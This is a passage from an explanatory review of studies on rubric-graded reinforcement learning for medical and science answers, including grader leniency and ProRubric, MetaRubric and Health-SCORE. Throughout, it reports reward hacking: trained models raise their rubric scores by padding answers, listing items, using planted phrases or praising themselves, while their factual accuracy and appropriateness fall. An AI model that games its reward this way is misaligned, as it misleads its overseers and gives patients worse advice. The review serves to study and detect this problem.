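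GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers in the final test, so any feature of the answers that it overrated during training would have raised the test score. The gain on GPQA is smaller, but it is more reliable evidence because those questions have an answer key.

In another experiment, the researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the grader saw besides the answer | HealthBench score after training |
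|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone accounts for 7.8 of the 12 points between the first and last rows, so the rubric itself adds about four points. Rubrics written by a model did about as well as those written by physicians, which makes the method cheap enough to use on a large scale.

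### Graders that give credit too easily

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a later study involving three of the same researchers, at Scale AI, tested whether rising rewards reflect better answers. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field, GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards for one run and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive grader, for another. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same rubrics but did not affect training. On the model's answers before this training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields.

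Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share, by weight, of the criteria the training grader had just begun to credit that all three panel members rejected.

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, rewards kept rising after real progress had stopped. In medicine, the panel's score for the model rose from 25% to 38% by step 250, then fell to 36% by step 450. The panel gave higher scores to larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, but the share of rejected credits rose by about 25 points in those runs too.

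The 15–21% for the strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, may be little more than its ordinary error rate. The panel gave the untrained model about 29% of the available points in medicine, and GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited 4.8% of all criteria, so about one in six of the criteria it credited would have been wrong before training. The same calculation gives roughly 32% for GPT-4o-mini, which explains most of its initial 39% but not the rise to 65%.

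On HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as grader, the model trained with the weak grader rose from 21.4% to a peak of 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by the end of training. The model trained with the strong grader ended at 31.6%. Training with the weak grader still produced a net gain of about six points, so the grader's mistakes reduced the benefit of training but didn't eliminate it.

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and sorted the explanations into three kinds of error:

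- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%).** The criterion requires two things and the answer contains one. An answer might give a drug's benefits but not the risks that the criterion also asks for.
- **Treating something implied as if it were stated (34.6%).** The grader infers the required claim from the context, although the answer never makes it.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The answer mentions a related idea or the general topic, and the grader accepts it in place of the specific claim.

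The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both graders and hardly changed during training.

The panel consists of models, so "wrong" here means that three stronger models disagreed with the training grader. On a separate set of answers marked by medical experts, the two training graders scored closer together, with a macro-F1 of 76.3 for GPT-4o-mini and 80.2 for GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers trained each set-up only once, but the difference between the graders appeared in both fields, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

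### Criteria that the rubric omits

A better grader corrects wrong verdicts, but it can't take points off for a fault that no criterion mentions. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for such faults by comparing answers from before and after the strong-grader run in medicine. The panel's three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

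The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 (from unrounded scores) |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The make-up of the rubrics may explain this. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that require correct statements or forbid something. During training, the model's success on the presence criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success on the second group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. As the model met more of the presence criteria, its answers contained more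 false claims, but the share of claims that were false showed no such link. The added errors therefore seem to come mainly from the model making more claims.

The judges' instructions may have exaggerated the preference for the untrained model. Judges had to rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer, and the untrained model wrote the shorter answers. No clinician compared the answers. The result was also weaker on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria and 22.5% of the weight goes to correctness and prohibitions. The trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 there, and judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model in 57% of the pairs with a clear winner.

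In science, training with the strong grader lowered overall quality by 0.31 points, compared with 1.65 for the weak one. In medicine, the losses were 0.95 and 2.26 points, respectively. These ratings come from one member of the panel, GPT-5.4. The strong grader therefore prevented much of the harm in both fields, though the untrained model still won most comparisons.

### Why a sum favours the easiest criteria

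*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) attributes worse answers to adding up the criteria, not to the medical criteria themselves. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts using the usual weighted sum of criteria and tested it on HealthBench in two ways. "Coverage" is the score on the criteria written for each conversation. "Appropriateness" is the score on HealthBench Consensus, whose physician-validated criteria include whether an emergency referral is clear and not buried in text. None of these criteria appeared in training.

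After training, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A developer who published only the usual HealthBench score would have reported an improvement. The model also wrote about four times as much. It answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

The direction of the result is more certain than its size, which depends on the grader.

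| Grader | Coverage, before and after | Appropriateness, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26.6 → 32.1 | 54.1 → 26.0 |
| Doubao-lite | 38.1 → 55.8 | 78.0 → 69.8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | – | 33.7 → 14.4 |

Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same family as the model that supplied the rewards, measured a much larger gain and a much smaller loss than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is also an imperfect standard, since its agreement with physicians is 0.62, slightly below the 0.65 between physicians. Still, all three graders measured a loss. Under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it appeared in each of three training runs and again in an 8-billion-parameter model, whose score fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

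The incentive follows from the formula. If a model meets criterion i with probability pᵢ, and all the weights are positive, its expected reward is

Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

If pᵢ is the probability that a response meets criterion i and wᵢ is that criterion's weight, raising pᵢ by one percentage point adds wᵢ/Σw points to the expected score, however hard the criterion is. A reminder to drink water can therefore add as much to the score as a correct decision about whether the patient needs hospital care, and the model can learn the reminder far more easily.

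The researchers checked this by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and grading them again. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, so a model could omit that advice, name one more relevant item and still increase its reward. Adding a risky, unnecessary test changed the reward by 0.3. Paraphrasing an answer moved the reward by about one point, so the effects of the deletion and the added test are too small to distinguish from noise in the grading.

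### What grouping the criteria recovers

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If the criteria in a group are independent, raising pᵢ by one point now adds

(group's weight / total weight) × (probability of meeting all the other criteria in the group).

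In a rubric of twelve equal criteria scored by a simple sum, raising the chance of meeting any criterion by one percentage point adds 0.083 points to the expected reward. If three of the criteria are grouped so that they earn credit only together, the same improvement on one of them adds 0.01 points when the model meets each of the other two 20% of the time, and 0.20 points when it meets each of them 90% of the time. Grouping therefore rewards completing a nearly finished group much more than gaining an isolated easy point. ProRubric also rewrites each group and adds a condition that fails the whole group, such as giving advice that delays urgent care.

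The researchers compared several versions, each trained three times, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the final grader.

| Training of the 4B model | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Grouped criteria with unchanged wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall mark for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
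| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

ProRubric did better than the weighted sum on both measures but recovered less than 40% of the lost appropriateness. It did no better than a single overall mark, the method that worked best for Gunjal and colleagues in 2025. Halving the length limit shortened answers by 42% but hardly helped, so length alone doesn't explain the loss of appropriateness. A strong penalty for moving away from the original model raised appropriateness to 49.3, but coverage then rose by less than two points.

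*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the rest of the loss to ProRubric still adding up its groups. The single-group version is evidence against this, because it has nothing to add up and its appropriateness was no higher, although in about two-thirds of its batches every answer received the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them. Missing criteria, the explanation Mahmoud and colleagues favour, probably account for much of the remaining loss. When the researchers added a single criterion requiring the model to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking, appropriateness rose to 34.2 with the weighted sum and 43.1 with ProRubric. That criterion closely resembles what the test measures, so some of the gain was to be expected.

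In medicine, ordinary supervised training did better than any of these methods. A copy of the 4B model trained to imitate high-scoring answers reached 66.3 on appropriateness, above the untrained model, and its HealthBench score was about the same as ProRubric's. But it lost 5.7 points on MedQA and 5.1 on GPQA Diamond.

The exam scores of the reinforcement-trained models changed much less. The researchers trained separate models for medicine and science, so the MedQA and GPQA rows below describe different models.

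| Test | Untrained | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, 4B | 65.2 | 62.6 | 65.1 |
| MedQA, 8B | 69.0 | 68.9 | 69.9 |
| GPQA Diamond, 4B | 41.1 | 44.7 | 43.9 |
| GPQA Diamond, 8B | 42.9 | 49.8 | 50.0 |

The three 4B models trained by weighted sum scored 46.8, 48.0 and 39.4 on GPQA Diamond, so their average gain of 3.6 points could be noise. The 8B model's gain of about seven points is more convincing. Its MedQA score stayed the same while its appropriateness fell by more than half, so anyone monitoring only the exam score would have missed the drop.

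In science, the judges disagreed about whether training on the weighted sum had made the answers worse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared 300 pairs of answers without a rubric and preferred the trained model's answer in 262 and the untrained model's in 3. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the trained model's answer in 15 and the untrained model's in 151, with no clear preference in the rest. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and the judges seem to have weighed those qualities differently. No scientists took part, so the comparisons don't show which answers they would rather use. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model's answers.

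### Planted preferences and credit for missing content

When a model drifts during ordinary training, researchers can't easily tell which of the grader's preferences caused it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, June 2026) avoids this problem by adding one known preference at a time. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B an ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever its answer contained a chosen feature: particular words, phrases of blessing, praise of its own answer or a fixed format. They tried each feature on HealthBench and on a set of instruction-following tasks, for a total of eight runs.

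| Training on HealthBench | Score afterwards | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | – |
| No planted preference | 47.4 | – |
| Particular words | 44.4 | 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | 43.2 | 68 |
| Self-praise | 36.1 | 460 |

Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most harm, leaving the model worse than before training. A preference tended to show up sooner if the favoured feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones. In two of the eight runs, including the one that rewarded a fixed format on HealthBench, the model never exploited the bonus. The planted bonus was large and its cause was known, so the study is good evidence that a grader's preference can damage a model. It doesn't show how strong such preferences are in real graders, and it used only one small model.

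Some graders give credit for content that isn't there. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model writes only that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marks the criterion as met.

In one experiment, GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a particular criterion, deleting everything that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only general remarks and kept the required content, the two graders still gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. Deleting the required content therefore lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate of giving credit by only 11 points more than deleting general remarks did. GPT-5.5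 may have left traces of the required content in some answers, which would make the graders look worse than they are.

In Fan and Yoon's training runs on HealthBench, rewards rose while the scores given by a panel of three stronger models fell. To address this, they score each criterion on whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present and whether the available evidence supports it, then use the lowest of the three scores. They also reword vague criteria during training, shift weight towards criteria the model keeps failing, and check whether a small model can answer questions about the case from the response alone.

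Compared with ordinary training, the method raised PubMedQA accuracy by 6 to 20 points and the accuracy part of HealthBench Hard by about 3 points. But the PubMedQA models had trained on other questions from the same set, with the correct label written into the rubric, so the PubMedQA gains aren't evidence of transfer to new kinds of task. The lead over the best competing training method was often tiny. With Qwen3-8B, the method scored 76.8% on PubMedQA and the competing method scored 76.6%. With Qwen3-4B, the competing method did slightly better on HealthBench Hard. Fan and Yoon ran each set-up only once, so differences this small can't establish which method is best.

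### Cases in which rubric training helped

Training on one set of criteria can improve results on another. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) condenses HealthBench's criteria for tasks with health data, such as interpreting laboratory results, into 29 reusable ones. For each prompt, a model selects the relevant criteria, about 11 on average. An answer gains a point for each good feature and loses one for each fault.

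The researchers at Optum AI used this reward to train Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. On new health-data conversations, the results were about as good as with the physicians' own criteria for each conversation, and better than with generic criteria or ones that GPT-4.1 wrote for each prompt. The advantage also held on HealthBench Hard and on a Chinese benchmark of clinical safety and effectiveness with different rubrics, which is evidence of transfer between tests. But GPT-4.1 marked all the answers against rubrics, so the tests share the weakness that Mahmoud and colleagues found, and nobody compared the answers without a rubric. Communication quality, which long answers might be expected to harm, stayed about the same. The researchers trained each set-up only once.

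The best human evidence comes from research planning. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) extracted research goals and ten criteria for each from published papers, including 6,872 on machine learning. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote a plan for each goal, and a frozen copy of it graded the plan. The copy could see the criteria, which made grading easier than planning. It counted a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific, having no overlooked flaws and avoiding needless cost.

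Machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plan for 70% of goals and judged it sounder and more likely to lead to good results. They also approved 84% of the rubric criteria. For medical papers and new preprints in other fields, plans graded by a panel of leading models showed relative improvements of 12% to 22%.

This success is surprising, because a version of the same Qwen model was the worst grader that Mahmoud and colleagues tested, wrongly crediting 37% of medical criteria and 31% of science criteria. Two features of the training may have made up for a lenient grader. The guidelines penalised faults that a list of required content would miss. The researchers also strictly limited the length of the plan after early versions had grown much longer, but let the model reason at any length beforehand. They didn't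 test these explanations against Mahmoud's set-up, and the tasks also differ. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts' preference doesn't show that the experiments would have worked.

### Detecting the problem during training

The reward keeps rising even after the panel's score stops improving, so developers need another signal to decide when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose one that needs no outside grader. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, collect its answers, and calculate how likely the model would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. Those answers become more likely as training teaches the model to meet the criteria unprompted. In the weak-grader runs, the signal stopped improving at about the same time as the panel's score, so a developer could have used it to stop training at that point. Developers can use the signal to detect when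 the model has stopped learning the rubric, but not to find faults that the rubric omits.

In the same experiment, the untrained model earned 75% of the points in medicine and 65% in science when the rubric was in its prompt. Without the rubric, the model did not come close to those scores after any amount of training. The untrained model could therefore already meet most of the criteria once it had seen them. Much of the improvement from training may come from learning to anticipate what a typical rubric contains.

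Wang and colleagues built an agent that searches the training logs for suspicious changes in the answers. It had access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the planted preference. In the six runs where hacking occurred, the best version of the agent estimated the start of the hacking to within 20 steps on average. The task would be harder in ordinary training, which may involve several preferences at once and has no known starting point to check against.

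Developers can also reward the missing quality directly. Baichuan-M3's training, for example, rewarded factual accuracy. Some methods drop criteria at random during training so the model can't rely on any one, and others give no credit for a criterion until the answer meets its prerequisites. No study has compared all these remedies on the same model with clinicians as judges.

### Frontier models

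None of these experiments trained a frontier model. The largest models had about 32 billion parameters, and the most dramatic result, the fall in appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0, came from a model with 4 billion. Within the range that Mahmoud and colleagues tested, larger models exploited a weak grader as much as smaller ones did. Frontier developers can use better graders, which substantially reduced the problem in these experiments. But they may have no grader stronger than the model they are training, and most of the experiments relied on such a grader to reveal the errors.

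Indirect evidence is mixed. OpenAI thinks long answers inflate HealthBench scores enough to warrant adjusting for length, yet GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged only 1,760 characters, compared with about 11,700 for the 4B model trained by weighted sum. Astra's answers therefore lack the most visible symptom, excessive length, but they could still omit something that no criterion mentions. Frontier models' scores also depend on knowing what a rubric requires. In a prompting experiment by Yang and colleagues, the same GPT-5 model scored 48.6% on health-data tasks with all 29 criteria in its prompt and 59.7% with only the relevant ones.

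No patient used any of the trained models in these studies, and no clinician compared a medical model's answers from before and after training. Physicians contributed only the criteria and the earlier verdicts that researchers used to check the graders. A trial like the one in Oxford would directly test whether a higher score still leads to better decisions if it randomly assigned participants to use the same model before or after rubric training.
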